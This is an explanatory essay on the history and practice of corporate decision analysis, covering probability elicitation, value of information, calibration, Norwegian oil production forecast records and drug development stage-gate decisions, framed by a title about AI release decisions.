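# Formal decision analysis in corporations and what its history implies for AI release decisions

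## What is decision analysis, and how does it work?

Decision analysis is a method for making hard choices under uncertainty. An analyst lists the options and the uncertain events that could affect them, then estimates the probability of each event and the value of each possible outcome. The options are compared by expected value, which is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes, or by expected utility, which also accounts for the decision-maker's dislike of risk. Academics at Harvard and Stanford developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s. Oil companies, drug companies and defence agencies adopted it, and many later stopped using it. AI developers face this kind of choice each time they decide whether to release a new model, hold it back or release it with restrictions.

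The options have to be things a person could commit to. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named the field, defined a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources. *Introduction to Decision Analysis* (Parnell and Bresnick, 2013) gives the example of a company making a purchase, which decides when it signs the contract because changing its mind after that costs money. Uncertain events are outside the decision-maker's control. Some quantities that seem uncertain are partly a choice. An analyst can split the price of a new product, for example, into a pricing strategy, which the company chooses, and the market's response, which it doesn't.

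Decision analysts usually express values in money. Howard wrote in a 1968 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), that analysts may have to put a price even on the loss of life or limb, and he saw no rational alternative. He later used a unit called the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. In his example, a 25-year-old man with $20,000 a year to spend would accept one micromort for $2.43, but no sum would persuade him to accept a risk of death above about 10%.

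Suppose an oil company holds the right to drill at one site. The well costs $20m, the company's geologists put the chance of oil at 25%, and oil would be worth $100m. The analyst draws a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in time order, and solves it backward from the last branch, which here is whether the site has oil. Drilling ends in a gain of $80m with probability 0.25 and a loss of $20m with probability 0.75, so its average, or expected, value is 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20 = $5m. Not drilling is worth nothing. On expected value the company should drill, and that would hold for any chance of oil above 20%.

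A company that could not survive a $20m loss might reasonably refuse to drill. Utility theory accounts for this by giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. One common utility curve is u(x) = −e^(−x/R), where R, the risk tolerance, is larger for companies more willing to take risks. The analyst computes the average utility of the gamble and converts it into a certain equivalent, the sum of money that the decision-maker would find exactly as good as the gamble. For a company with a risk tolerance of $200m, the well has a certain equivalent of about $0.7m. For a company with a risk tolerance of $100m, it is about −$2.8m, so that company should not drill, even though the two companies agree on every fact.

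### Probability as a degree of belief

The 25% looks like the weakest number here. Nobody will drill the same site a hundred times and count the successes, so it can't be a frequency in the ordinary sense. Decision analysts treat it as a degree of belief based on what the geologists know. In his 1968 paper, Howard used a coin to contrast two views of probability. On the objective view, the coin has a probability of landing heads, which one could measure by tossing it many times. On the subjective view, a person assigns a probability to heads from everything they know about the coin, and may do so before the first toss. Howard thought the subjective view was indispensable for one-off choices, such as those of a space programme that must make its decisions on the strength of a single launch of a hundred-million-dollar rocket.

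Most statisticians of the time disagreed. Cabantous and Gond (2015), in *The Resistible Rise of Bayesian Thinking in Management*, trace the quarrel to Bayes' rule, the eighteenth-century formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule needs a starting probability, and Thomas Bayes had suggested that a person who knows nothing should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. The founders of modern statistics, including Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, considered this illegitimate. Fisher wrote in 1925 that the theory was "founded upon an error, and must be wholly rejected". These statisticians defined probability as the long-run frequency of an event over many trials, which excluded personal opinion. By then, scientists also used "subjective" as an insult, meaning capricious or arbitrary.

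Defenders of degrees of belief answered by showing how to measure and justify them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability as the stake they would put up for a prize, divided by the prize. Someone willing to pay $25 for a ticket that yields $100 if there is oil therefore assigns oil a probability of 25%. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard "Jimmy" Savage derived such probabilities from axioms about consistent choice and showed that they obey the same mathematical laws as frequencies. Savage's axioms make a person's beliefs consistent with one another but do not make them accurate, so a geologist could be perfectly consistent and wrong about every site.

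### Harvard, Stanford and the name

Business schools were more receptive to the idea than statistics departments. Howard Raiffa moved from Columbia's statistics department to Harvard Business School, where he worked with Robert Schlaifer and found that management students readily accepted probabilities that expressed a judgement about the future. Raiffa later described his change of mind as a "religious-like conversion". He and Schlaifer published a technical treatise in 1961, and Raiffa ran a research seminar on decisions under uncertainty with John Pratt until 1964. His 1968 book brought the method to managers.

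Howard came to decision analysis from engineering. In the mid-1960s, General Electric's nuclear engineers asked him whether to add a superheater (a device that raises the temperature of the steam) to a reactor. Howard's 1966 paper *Decision Analysis: Applied Decision Theory* gave the field its name. Cabantous and Gond interpret both the new name and Howard's decision to combine the theory with systems analysis, so that it could handle large problems, as partly an appeal to engineers. The consulting side of the field developed at the Stanford Research Institute. James Matheson, who led the institute's Decision Analysis Group, recalls in SmartOrg's *What we learned in 50 years* that the group grew to over 40 people between 1966 and about 1980.

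### Eliciting a probability from an expert

The consultants needed a way to get probabilities from people who were not used to thinking in numbers. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes the group's method, a structured interview that they called encoding and that is now usually called probability elicitation. The interview has five phases, and how each is handled matters more than one might expect.

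The interviewer first asks about motives, because an expert may have reasons to bias the answer. A sales manager who expects his bosses to judge him against his forecast, for example, will forecast low. The interviewer explains that a probability is not a promise, and asks openly who might gain or lose from the estimate. Even well-meaning experts can bias their answers. Two consultants in the Howard and Matheson collection found that some health specialists leaned towards caution because they cared more about management making what they saw as the right decision than about it having the best information.

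Next, the two of them define the event in a way that passes the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who knew the future should be able to say what happened without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1974" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know what kind of wheat, which exchange and which day. The closing price of durum wheat at the Chicago exchange on a named date passes. For the well, "there is oil" fails because even a trace would count, but "the well produces more than 1,000 barrels a day in a thirty-day test" would pass.

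Next, the interviewer tries to reduce the expert's biases before asking for any probability. People tend to start from a handy figure, such as last year's result or the current plan, and adjust too little from it. They also overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, and find an outcome likely when someone has told a good story about how it could happen. One remedy is to ask the expert to imagine that an extreme result has already happened and explain why. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, report that people find this fairly easy and that it brings out unstated assumptions.

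The interviewer then asks for probabilities. The favoured tool is the probability wheel, a disc with an orange sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer offers a geologist a choice between winning $100 if the well strikes oil and winning $100 if the spun wheel stops with the pointer on orange. If the geologist prefers the well, the interviewer increases the orange share, and if the geologist prefers the wheel, the interviewer reduces it. When the geologist can't choose, the orange share is the geologist's probability that the well will strike oil. The interviewer deliberately makes the first comparisons easy. For a quantity such as the size of the find, the interviewer repeats the exercise at five to ten values, in no particular order, without showing the expert the curve they form.

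The wheel works for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, because people can't judge very thin slices by eye. For rarer events the manual, written by two of the leading specialists in eliciting probabilities, suggests familiar comparisons, such as ten heads in a row (about 1 in 1,000) or a royal flush at poker (given as roughly 1 in 65,000). But 1 in 65,000 is the chance of any straight flush. The chance of a royal flush in five cards is about 1 in 650,000, so the manual is wrong by a factor of ten on odds that can be calculated exactly.

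Finally, the interviewer checks the answers by drawing the curve and offering the expert new pairs of bets that should look equally good if the curve is right. In one of the manual's illustrations, the curve for the number of tanks in use in a certain country five years later has two humps. This would make sense if the expert is thinking of two cases, a tank that works only in the desert and one that also works in the tropics. The analyst would then do better to put whether the tank works in the tropics into the tree as a separate event. A typical interview took 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of them the preliminaries took longer than eliciting the numbers.

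The protocol rests on consulting experience and on the laboratory research of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who advised the group. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein conceded that the psychological experiments of the day showed how well people judged probabilities but did not develop ways to improve those judgments. There were good reasons for the wheel and for each of the five phases, but rather little measurement of how well the whole protocol worked.

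### What a survey is worth

The company could also commission a seismic survey before it drills. The survey comes out positive at 80% of sites that have oil and at 20% of dry ones. The probability of a positive result is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, and by Bayes' rule a positive result raises the chance of oil to 0.20 / 0.35, or about 57%. Drilling is then worth about $37m. A negative result cuts the chance of oil to about 8%, and drilling would lose more than $12m on average, so the company does not drill. A company that drills only after a positive result can expect 0.35 × $37.1m = $13m before it pays for the survey. Without the survey the site was worth $5m, so the company should pay up to $8m for it.

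That $8m is the value of information, which is how much a test or a delay improves the expected result by giving the company a chance to change its choice. Howard set an upper limit on this value by imagining a clairvoyant for hire, who plays the same role in decision analysis as the ideal heat engine does in thermodynamics. With a clairvoyant, the company would drill only where there was oil, which is worth 0.25 × $80m = $20m, or $15m more than it could expect without new information. No survey can be worth more than that $15m.

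The value depends heavily on where the geologists started.

| Chance of oil before the survey | Drill at once | Drill only after a positive survey | Most the survey is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$15m | −$0.6m | nothing |
| 15% | −$5m | $6.2m | $6.2m |
| 20% | $0m | $9.6m | $9.6m |
| 25% | $5m | $13m | $8m |
| 40% | $20m | $23.2m | $3.2m |
| 50% | $30m | $30m | nothing |

The survey is worth most at 20%, where the company is indifferent between drilling and not drilling. At 5%, even a positive result would not justify the well. At 50%, a negative result would only lower the chance to the break-even point, so the company loses nothing by drilling regardless. In *Would You Know a Good Decision if You Saw One?*, written for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Reidar Bratvold and Steve Begg complain that professionals in their industry often miss this and treat reducing uncertainty as good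 in itself. Their example is a well that would bring either $10m or $100m after costs. The outcome is very uncertain, but the company should pay nothing to learn more before drilling because the well is profitable either way.

### Calibration

Any error in the 25% estimate carries through to all of these sums. A single well can't reveal such an error, because both oil and a dry hole were possible, but many forecasts together can. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the sites that a geologist rates at 25%, about a quarter should have oil. If only 15% do, the company loses an average of $5m per well when it expected to make $5m. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a geologist who gave every site in the region the regional average would be well calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

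Untrained people are bad at judging how uncertain they are. E. C. Capen of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, whose 1976 paper is in the Howard and Matheson collection, asked more than 1,200 people at meetings of petroleum engineers ten factual questions, such as the length of the Amazon. Each group answered with ranges and was told how sure to be that each range contained the true answer. Some groups had to be 98% sure and others only 30%, but this made almost no difference. On average, about 68% of the true answers fell outside the ranges. Even when Capen had warned a group about this, its ranges missed more than half of the answers when they should have missed one in ten.

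Capen admitted he could not prove that engineers also set their ranges too narrow in geology, which they may know better than general knowledge, but two of his arguments are fairly good. Colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute had tested executives on figures from their own companies' annual reports, and the ranges were still too narrow. Capen also had people estimate the number of beans in a jar, which does not depend on memory. Only 12 of the 33 ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of contained the right number, 951.

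Practice helped up to a point. After several tests, the executives' ranges, which were meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, contained it about 70% of the time and stopped improving. Weather forecasters were the exception, and some showed little or no bias. They learn within a day or so whether it rained, and then they can try again. An oil company may wait years to learn how a forecast turned out, and by then, Capen remarked, the forecaster has retired, been promoted or been removed.

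### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision analysts judge a decision by whether it fits the decision-maker's beliefs, options and preferences at the time, and an outcome by whether the decision-maker likes it. Parnell and Bresnick expect good decisions to produce more good outcomes over the long run, but don't guarantee one in any single case. Drilling the well at once was the right decision on the figures given, even though it had a three in four chance of failing.

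The distinction is sound, but it makes the method hard to test. Suppose the company drills ten such wells, each independent of the others, and the 25% estimate is exactly right. The ten wells cost $200m, so the company needs three strikes to make a profit, and the chance of three or more is only about 47%. In the other 53% of cases, a rival that drilled nothing does at least as well. After a hundred wells, the company would still have about a one in ten chance of having lost money. Few boards make a hundred comparable decisions of that size, and when they turn a site down, they usually don't find out what was under it.

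## How did decision analysis spread in oil companies, and did forecasts improve?

Oil companies make more comparable decisions than most companies do. They drill many wells, each well costs enough to justify some analysis, and a dry hole at one site seldom affects the next. They also find out what was under every site they drill. The decisions come in stages, which suits a decision tree. A company can give up after a poor seismic survey or after finding too little oil to be worth producing.

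Geologists learn whether a well has struck oil when the drilling stops, but engineers who forecast how much a whole field will produce wait years for the result. In the North Sea, about seven years passed on average between the first spending on exploration and the commitment to develop a field, and the first oil took another three or four years, according to Macmillan's doctoral thesis at the University of Aberdeen, *Risk, Uncertainty and Investment Decision-Making in the Upstream Oil and Gas Industry* (2000).

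### From hunches to company procedure

In the 1950s Charles Jackson Grayson, a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, studied how independent oil producers in and around Oklahoma and Kansas decided whether to drill. His dissertation, finished in 1958, eight years before Howard named the field, contained numerous decision trees, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society. It became a book, *Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1960). In excerpts on the investment site Novel Investor, Grayson writes that producers sometimes relied on "hunches, rumors, waves of optimism" or what they had eaten for breakfast. He also asked producers which hypothetical drilling deals they would accept and drew their utility curves from the answers.

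A small producer could apply decision analysis one well at a time. *Decision Analysis and Its Application in the Choice Between Two Wildcat Oil Ventures* (1986) describes a producer who chose between two sites using a decision tree adjusted for his attitude to risk. Large companies had to change how whole departments made forecasts. By 1976, Capen's tests at Atlantic Richfield had shown that engineers set the ranges in their estimates far too narrow, and he blamed the same habit for the industry's large cost overruns and low returns. He advised people to record their predictions and compare them with the results.

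Decision analysis spread slowly. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, in *Production Forecasting* (2020), recall that when one of them worked on a major Norwegian development in the mid-1980s, "uncertainty" was not in the vocabulary. Each year's forecast was a single number, often in double precision (about sixteen significant figures). By 2012, staff at the Norwegian company Statoil (now Equinor) could write that it required a thorough uncertainty analysis before any investment decision and chose between projects on their mean values.

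Chevron became the industry's best-known example. In 2010 it won the annual award for the best application of decision analysis from the Decision Analysis Society, the field's professional body. In a 2013 lecture, *Decision-Making in Oil & Gas*, Reidar Bratvold listed five good things about how the industry makes decisions, with Chevron's award first, and twelve bad ones. A panel of the society's members chooses the winner, so the award is evidence that other decision analysts thought Chevron practised the method well, but much weaker evidence that the method made Chevron more money.

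Macmillan's thesis gives a better idea of how far the method had spread by the end of the 1990s. She interviewed staff at 27 of the 31 companies operating in the UK's oil and gas industry in March 1998, and scored 20 of the companies on 14 practices. One of these was Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to build a range of possible totals.

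| Practice | Routine use | Partial use | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value from a decision tree | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Monte Carlo range for the oil at an undrilled site | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Low, middle and high reserves in the financial model | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Monte Carlo range for the reserves of a producing field | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Utility curves | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Most of the companies used probabilities to decide where to drill. Hardly any used them for fields already in production, where far more money was at stake, and none routinely used the utility curves that Grayson had drawn four decades earlier. A later survey of 308 oil professionals, *Perceived Value and Popularity of Decision Analysis Tools in Upstream Asset Valuations*, found that the industry accepted some tools universally and others partially, and had not embraced the rest.

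### Did the companies that used it do better?

Macmillan thought uptake was patchy partly because nobody had shown that the method was worthwhile. She quotes the decision analyst Robert Clemen, who wrote in 1999 that "asking whether decision analysis works is risky", because consultants and academics could lose clients or jobs if the answer was no.

For her own test, she gave each company up to two points per practice, for a maximum of 28, and the totals ran from 3 to 17. She then ranked the companies on seven measures of performance and calculated how closely each ranking correlated with the ranking by score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.70 for proven oil and gas reserves, 0.66 for an outside estimate of the value of the company's UK fields and exploration prospects, 0.60 for a ranking by the brokerage Prudential Securities that combined nine financial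 measures, and 0.54 for stock market value. All four were statistically significant. The correlations with the ratio of share price to earnings (0.30) and return on equity (0.25) were not.

Macmillan concluded that use of decision analysis was associated with business success, but she did not claim that one caused the other. Successful companies might have adopted the method after they succeeded. To establish the cause, she would have had to randomly assign companies to use the method or go without it for years, and she doubted that their shareholders would agree.

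Three of these results are also tied to company size. Macmillan herself used reserves and stock market value as indicators of size, and the value of a company's UK fields rises with the number it owns. Big companies can afford specialists and software, so these results could have appeared even if the method had never improved a decision. The Prudential ranking was meant to be independent of size, but it covered only nine of her companies and its correlation was barely significant. Macmillan argued that the result for return on equity was weak because profits in 1998 came from decisions taken up to fifteen years earlier, before most of the companies used the method routinely. That is plausible, but it also means that her data could not have shown whether the method raised returns.

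Bickel and Bratvold (2008), in *From Uncertainty Quantification to Decision Making in the Oil and Gas Industry*, surveyed 494 oil and gas professionals about the previous five years. The answer was an unequivocal yes on whether the industry had become better at quantifying uncertainty, but a qualified no on whether its decisions had improved as a result. These were opinions, and few respondents could have known how their companies' rejected projects would have turned out.

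One part of the survey suggests that the effort had gone more into geology than prices. Of the respondents, 82% rated the geology below ground as an important or significant influence on how an investment performed, and 78% said the same of oil and gas prices. Yet 47% wanted more than minor improvements in how companies modelled uncertainty in the geology, while only 29% wanted them for prices, so respondents were mostly asking for more detail on the subject they already knew best. Newman, Begg and Welsh of the University of Adelaide, in *Why aren't decisions for oil and gas projects always made the way...*, have since asked companies directly whether and why they use the method.

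### The Norwegian record

Records of past forecasts are better evidence than opinions, but oil companies keep theirs secret. Norway's petroleum regulator, however, collects them. A company that commits to developing a field there must report how much oil it expects the field to produce each year, with a low and a high estimate. Production should have a 10% chance of falling below the low estimate and a 10% chance of exceeding the high one, so the range should contain the result 80% of the time. Bratvold and colleagues got access to the forecasts under a confidentiality agreement and compared those for fields approved between 1995 and 2017 with what the fields produced.

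They first removed the effect of late starts. About 69% of the projects began producing late and 17% began early, and the average delay was 202 days. They then added up each field's first four years of production, because early oil counts most towards a project's value and because companies often invest again in older fields, which changes the project that the original forecast described. Of the 55 fields left at this point, 32 had usable ranges. Some of the other forecasts had no low and high estimates, or had both equal to the mean.

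If the ranges had been right, about 26 of the 32 fields would have produced an amount inside them, but only 10 did. About three fields should have beaten their high estimate and about three should have fallen below their low estimate. Three did beat the high estimate, but 19 fell below the low one. Production fell short of the central forecast at 27 of the 32 fields, and about 30% of the fields produced less than half of what their operators had forecast.

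Erik Nesvold and Bratvold's *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (2022) included newer fields and recovered forecasts that the 2020 study had discarded because of misprints. It covered 71 fields, 66 of them with four years of production. The results were a little better, but still poor.

| After four years of production | If forecasts were calibrated | 32 fields (2020) | 66 fields (2022) |
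|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate | 10% | 59% | about 40% |
| Inside the range | 80% | 31% | about 50% |
| Below the central forecast | about 50% | 84% | almost 70% |

The comparison rests partly on assumptions. The companies reported a mean, and Bratvold and colleagues treated it as a median, the value that production is as likely to exceed as not. Production can't go below zero but can occasionally be very large, so the mean is usually a little above the median, and slightly more than half of the fields would fall short of it even if the forecasts were perfect. The difference between the mean and the median was small in these data. A more serious problem is that the regulator's early guidelines did not state which probabilities the low and high estimates should represent. But even if some companies had meant their low estimate to have a one in four chance of being too high, 19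 misses out of 32 would still be far too many.

Bratvold and colleagues also suspect that many companies worked out a single base case and then put a range around it, without properly analyzing uncertainty. If so, the Norwegian record shows what companies submit when a regulator requires probabilities, not how well careful probability elicitation works.

Over ten years, the average field in the larger group caught up with its forecast, but by then the companies had put in more money and abandoned some of the worst fields. Late oil is also worth less than early oil, so in a companion paper, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (2022), Nesvold and Bratvold discounted production at 8.5% a year. After discounting, production in the first four years was on average 23.7% below forecast, and 30.6% below when they included late starts. An investor who relied on these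 forecasts would have approved some fields that were not worth developing.

The forecasts did not improve over the period. Bratvold and colleagues' smoothed curve of the average shortfall by year of approval went from about 51% for fields approved in 1996 to a surplus of 7% in 2008, then back to a shortfall of 51% by 2017. The last three years of the curve are based on only one to three years of production per field, so the final figure is uncertain. But in the larger group, two different trend lines both showed forecasts getting worse. The proportion of fields inside their forecast ranges was below 80% in every year and did not rise.

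Over the same 22 years, the annual number of technical papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%. Statoil's staff contributed 59. Weather forecasting improved enough in that time that a seven-day forecast became as accurate as a five-day forecast had been at the start. Bratvold and colleagues observe that the oil industry put far more work into producing probabilities than into checking whether they were any good.

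### Honest error or deliberate inflation

When a field underperforms, its engineers can usually name a cause, such as a late rig or an unexpected fault in the rock. Bratvold and colleagues reject bad luck as a general explanation, because luck would have produced about as many pleasant surprises as unpleasant ones. That leaves delusion and deception, two explanations they take from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish specialist in large projects.

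Delusion is an honest error that forecasters make when they concentrate on the details of their own project, imagine it going to plan, and don't ask how similar projects turned out. Deception is deliberate, as when a team that wants its project approved reports more oil or lower costs than it expects. Forecasters need feedback to correct honest errors, but preventing deception requires giving them a reason to tell the truth.

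As evidence of deception, the 2020 study found that forecasts were more inflated when oil prices were low. The oil price in a given year accounted for only 5% of the variation in that year's smoothed shortfall, but the price three years earlier accounted for 57%. Bratvold and colleagues saw no reason for low prices to make geologists more optimistic about the rock. Low prices do make a project harder to justify, though, and a higher production forecast can make up the difference.

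This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both the oil price and a smoothed curve move slowly, and two slow-moving series over 22 years can easily line up by chance, especially when researchers try several lags. The companion paper tested whether 16 features of the fields, including the oil price two years before the decision, predicted the bias. Nesvold and Bratvold thought beforehand that high prices might make forecasts more optimistic, which is the opposite of the earlier pattern. None of the machine-learning methods they tried predicted a field's shortfall better than guessing the average. Size, water depth, complexity and year of approval did not help predict it either. Two ratings of reservoir quality showed a weak link, but the regulator updates those ratings after production starts.

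Other evidence doesn't clearly support either explanation. Equinor, which funded the research, let the researchers compare the forecasts sent to the government for 12 fields with the companies' internal plans. The two were almost identical, so the companies were not giving the government rosier forecasts than they used themselves. If anyone inflated the numbers, they did so before the numbers reached the people who approved the investment. In an earlier study of projects around the world, by Neeraj Nandurdikar and Luke Wallace of the consultancy Independent Project Analysis, teams rated 75% of their own forecasts good or excellent, but those fields did no better against their forecasts than the rest. This looks more like delusion, although a team that had inflated its forecast would be unlikely to rate it poor.

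Duane McVay, a petroleum engineer at Texas A&M University, thinks the distinction matters less than the incentives. In *Industry Needs Re-Education in Uncertainty Assessment* (2015), he argued that staff who want to win bids, secure a budget and avoid disappointing their bosses learn to give the optimistic forecasts that get approved, whether or not they intend to deceive anyone. He added that companies rarely check forecasts against results afterwards, and blame disappointing results on unforeseen circumstances.

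### What simple corrections achieved

Reference-class forecasting lets a company correct its forecasts without knowing whether the errors were honest mistakes. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) credits the idea to Kahneman and Tversky and sets out three steps. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project within that distribution, without trying to predict the particular things that might go wrong.

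Kahneman's own example was a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum. Its members estimated that they needed between 18 and 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

Nesvold and Bratvold built a reference-class forecast for oil from 19 closed Norwegian fields whose full production history was known. For each new field, they averaged the shapes of the 19 production curves, giving more weight to fields of similar size, then scaled the average curve to the new field's expected life and total volume. The low estimate was 0.4 times this central forecast and the high estimate was 1.6 times. The calculation costs almost nothing and requires no geologist. It corrects the timing of production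 and the width of the range, but it uses the operator's own estimate of the field's total yield, so an operator who inflates that total will inflate the corrected forecast too.

They also tried two ways of adjusting the operators' forecasts. One discards the operator's range and multiplies the central forecast by three numbers to produce a new low, central and high estimate. The other keeps the operator's range and multiplies each of the three estimates by its own number. Suppose that an operator expects a field to produce 10 million cubic metres of oil in its first four years, with a low estimate of 7 million and a high estimate of 13 million. With the multipliers that Nesvold and Bratvold calculated for the fourth year, the forecasts would become:

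| Millions of cubic metres | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's forecast | 7.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Adjusted from the central forecast only | 3.1 | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| Adjusted from all three estimates | 3.0 | 7.9 | 12.9 |

The central forecast drops by about a fifth and the low estimate by more than half, while the high estimate barely changes or falls slightly. A company planning with these numbers has to ask whether it could accept an outcome of 3 million cubic metres, which the original forecast gave it no reason to consider.

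To test the corrections, the researchers calculated the multipliers from nine-tenths of the fields and applied them to the remaining tenth, repeating this until every field had been tested. All three methods removed nearly all of the optimism, and the corrected ranges contained about as many of the actual results as they should. The researchers also scored the forecasts on accuracy and precision combined, with the reference-class forecast set at zero. The operators' own forecasts scored below zero in every year of production, while both adjusted versions scored slightly above zero.

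Corrections that started from the operator's whole range worked no better than those that started from the central forecast alone. The operators' low and high estimates had therefore added almost no information, and the central forecasts contained only a little. This is uncomfortable for an industry that builds a hundred or more three-dimensional models of a field to produce those ranges. Nesvold and Bratvold wanted companies to use simpler models and record how well the forecasts did, not to give up on probabilities. They admitted that geoscientists would find the corrections "deeply unsatisfactory".

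The corrections worked less well when the researchers tested them the way a company would have to use them. They calculated the multipliers from fields that started production between 1995 and 2013, and applied them to fields that started between 2014 and 2020. The corrected ranges were much better than the originals, but the fields still produced well below the corrected central forecasts. The newer forecasts had been even more optimistic than the old ones, so the correction was too small. Multipliers calculated from small fields did work well for large fields. A company that uses such a correction needs to keep updating it and watch for teams that learn the multiplier and raise their forecasts to cancel it out.

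McVay's alternative is to train the forecasters. Throughout the semester, he asks his students for ranges and probabilities on engineering questions, general knowledge and football scores, and tells them how often they were right. Most start out badly overconfident, and many learn to widen their ranges. They improve more when he grades their probabilities with a rule that penalises confident wrong answers, because grades affect job offers. He wants companies to tie pay and promotion to forecasts in the same way, but not project by project. An analyst who is held responsible for each failure separately will start to forecast too low, and the company will turn down fields it should have developed.

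## How do drug companies use probabilities when they decide to continue or stop a drug?

Before each phase of clinical trials, a drug company's managers hold a review, or stage gate, where they decide whether to keep funding the drug. Phase 1 tests the drug's safety and dose in a small group of people. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works in patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. If phase 3 succeeds, a regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug.

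An industry analysis of 7,455 drug development programmes between 2006 and 2015, cited in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, put the chance of getting from phase 1 to approval at 9.6%. The analysts got this figure by multiplying the pass rates of the three trial phases and the regulator's review. Phase 2 had the lowest pass rate, at 30.7%. These estimates depend on how trials are counted. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, which filled in trials missing from the records, put the phase 2 pass rate at 58.3% and the overall chance at 13.8%.

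To see how these rates affect the value of a drug, suppose that a drug would be worth $1,000m to the company on the day a regulator approves it. The analyst solves the tree backward, as for the oil well, and subtracts the cost of each step. (A real analysis would also discount later money.)

| Step | Cost | Chance of passing | Value of the drug before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | $10m | 60% | $27m |
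| Phase 2 | $40m | 30% | $62m |
| Phase 3 | $200m | 60% | $340m |
| Regulator's review | little | 90% | $900m |

The drug has a 9.7% chance of getting all the way through, and it is worth starting only because the company can stop along the way. If the company had to commit the full $250m on the first day, it would lose $153m on average.

Drug companies call the 9.7% the probability of technical and regulatory success. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) describes how they can estimate it by combining data with their own experts' judgement. Past success rates vary by disease. The rate was 6.2% for psychiatric drugs in the industry analysis and 14.0% for infectious diseases in *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022), so the choice of reference class matters here as it does in oil.

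### How SmithKline Beecham chose its projects

Raising the estimated chance that this drug passes phase 2 from 30% to 40% would raise its value from $27m to $48m, so teams competing for the same budget have an obvious reason to argue for the higher estimate. R&D Today quotes one manager's summary of the problem: "Figures can't lie, but liars can figure". Sharpe and Keelin (1998), in *How SmithKline-Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions*, describe a drug company that got most of its information about each project from the people who wanted money for it. Each team presented a single plan as the only workable one.

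In 1993 the company tried a different approach, requiring every team to propose four versions of its project: the current plan, a larger or faster one, a smaller one, and a minimal one that closed the project but saved as much as possible of what the team had learned. According to an HSTalks lecture on the case, senior managers met to approve these options before anyone put a value on them. A manager who wanted another option had to ask for it at that meeting.

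Next, an analysis team independent of the projects valued the options using decision trees. With help from colleagues and consultants outside the team, it compiled the same kinds of information about every project and ran the same analyses on each, so that no team leader could choose the most flattering one. Each project got a high and a low value, and the managers questioned these figures openly until they were satisfied. An internal group then put together the best portfolio from all the options, and the managers could discuss it at a third meeting without reopening the argument about each drug.

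Sharpe and Keelin, quoted by Parnell and Bresnick, write that top managers believed the new portfolio was worth $2.6bn, or 30%, more than the old one for the same spending. The estimated return on additional investment had risen from 5:1 to 15:1. The managers had set out to cut the development budget but instead raised it by more than half.

Sharpe was a SmithKline Beecham executive and Keelin a decision analysis consultant, so both had an interest in the result. EVERSANA, a firm that advises drug companies, says that one of its executives worked on the article with colleagues, and that this team later applied similar methods at most of the large drug companies. The $2.6bn was an increase in expected value calculated by the process itself, not money the company had earned. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013) makes this point and calls the link between portfolio management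 and profits very difficult to prove. Parnell and Bresnick's claim of a "dramatic increase in shareholder value" goes further than the evidence.

Some of the gain was probably real, because a team that has to say what it would do with half the money may find that it would lose very little. But it isn't clear that SmithKline Beecham became better at developing drugs. It merged with Glaxo Wellcome in 2000 to form GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). According to a press report quoted in Isegoria's *Bureaucracy Buster?* (2006), GSK's chief executive later acknowledged that both companies had been stumbling in drug development at the time. That isn't a fair test of the 1993 process, because many of the drugs that were late or failing in 2000 had been started before it.

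### Assurance

A decision tree for a drug needs the probability that each trial will succeed. For years, GSK mistakenly used a trial's power as that probability at major milestones, according to *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* (Stylianou, Blanks and colleagues, 2022). Power is the chance of a statistically significant result if the drug works as well as statisticians have assumed, and they usually make a trial large enough to have 80% or 90% power. GSK's phase 3 trials nominally had 90% power, but the industry's phase 3 trials succeeded much less often than that.

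Assurance corrects this by averaging the trial's chance of success over what experts believe about the drug. Suppose they think the drug has a 60% chance of working. The trial would succeed 90% of the time if the drug works and 2.5% of the time, by luck, if it doesn't. The assurance is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.55. Even a bigger trial with 100% power would only raise it to 0.61, because most of the doubt is about whether the drug works.

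The experts can also assign probabilities to several possible effect sizes. *Using prior elicitation and Bayesian thinking to help shape decision making* (Best, 2015) gives an example from GSK in which the trial has 90% power to detect a 2-point improvement on a symptom scale.

| True effect | Chance that the trial succeeds | Experts' belief | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 20% | 0.5% |
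| 1 point | 36% | 30% | 10.8% |
| 2 points | 90% | 40% | 36.0% |
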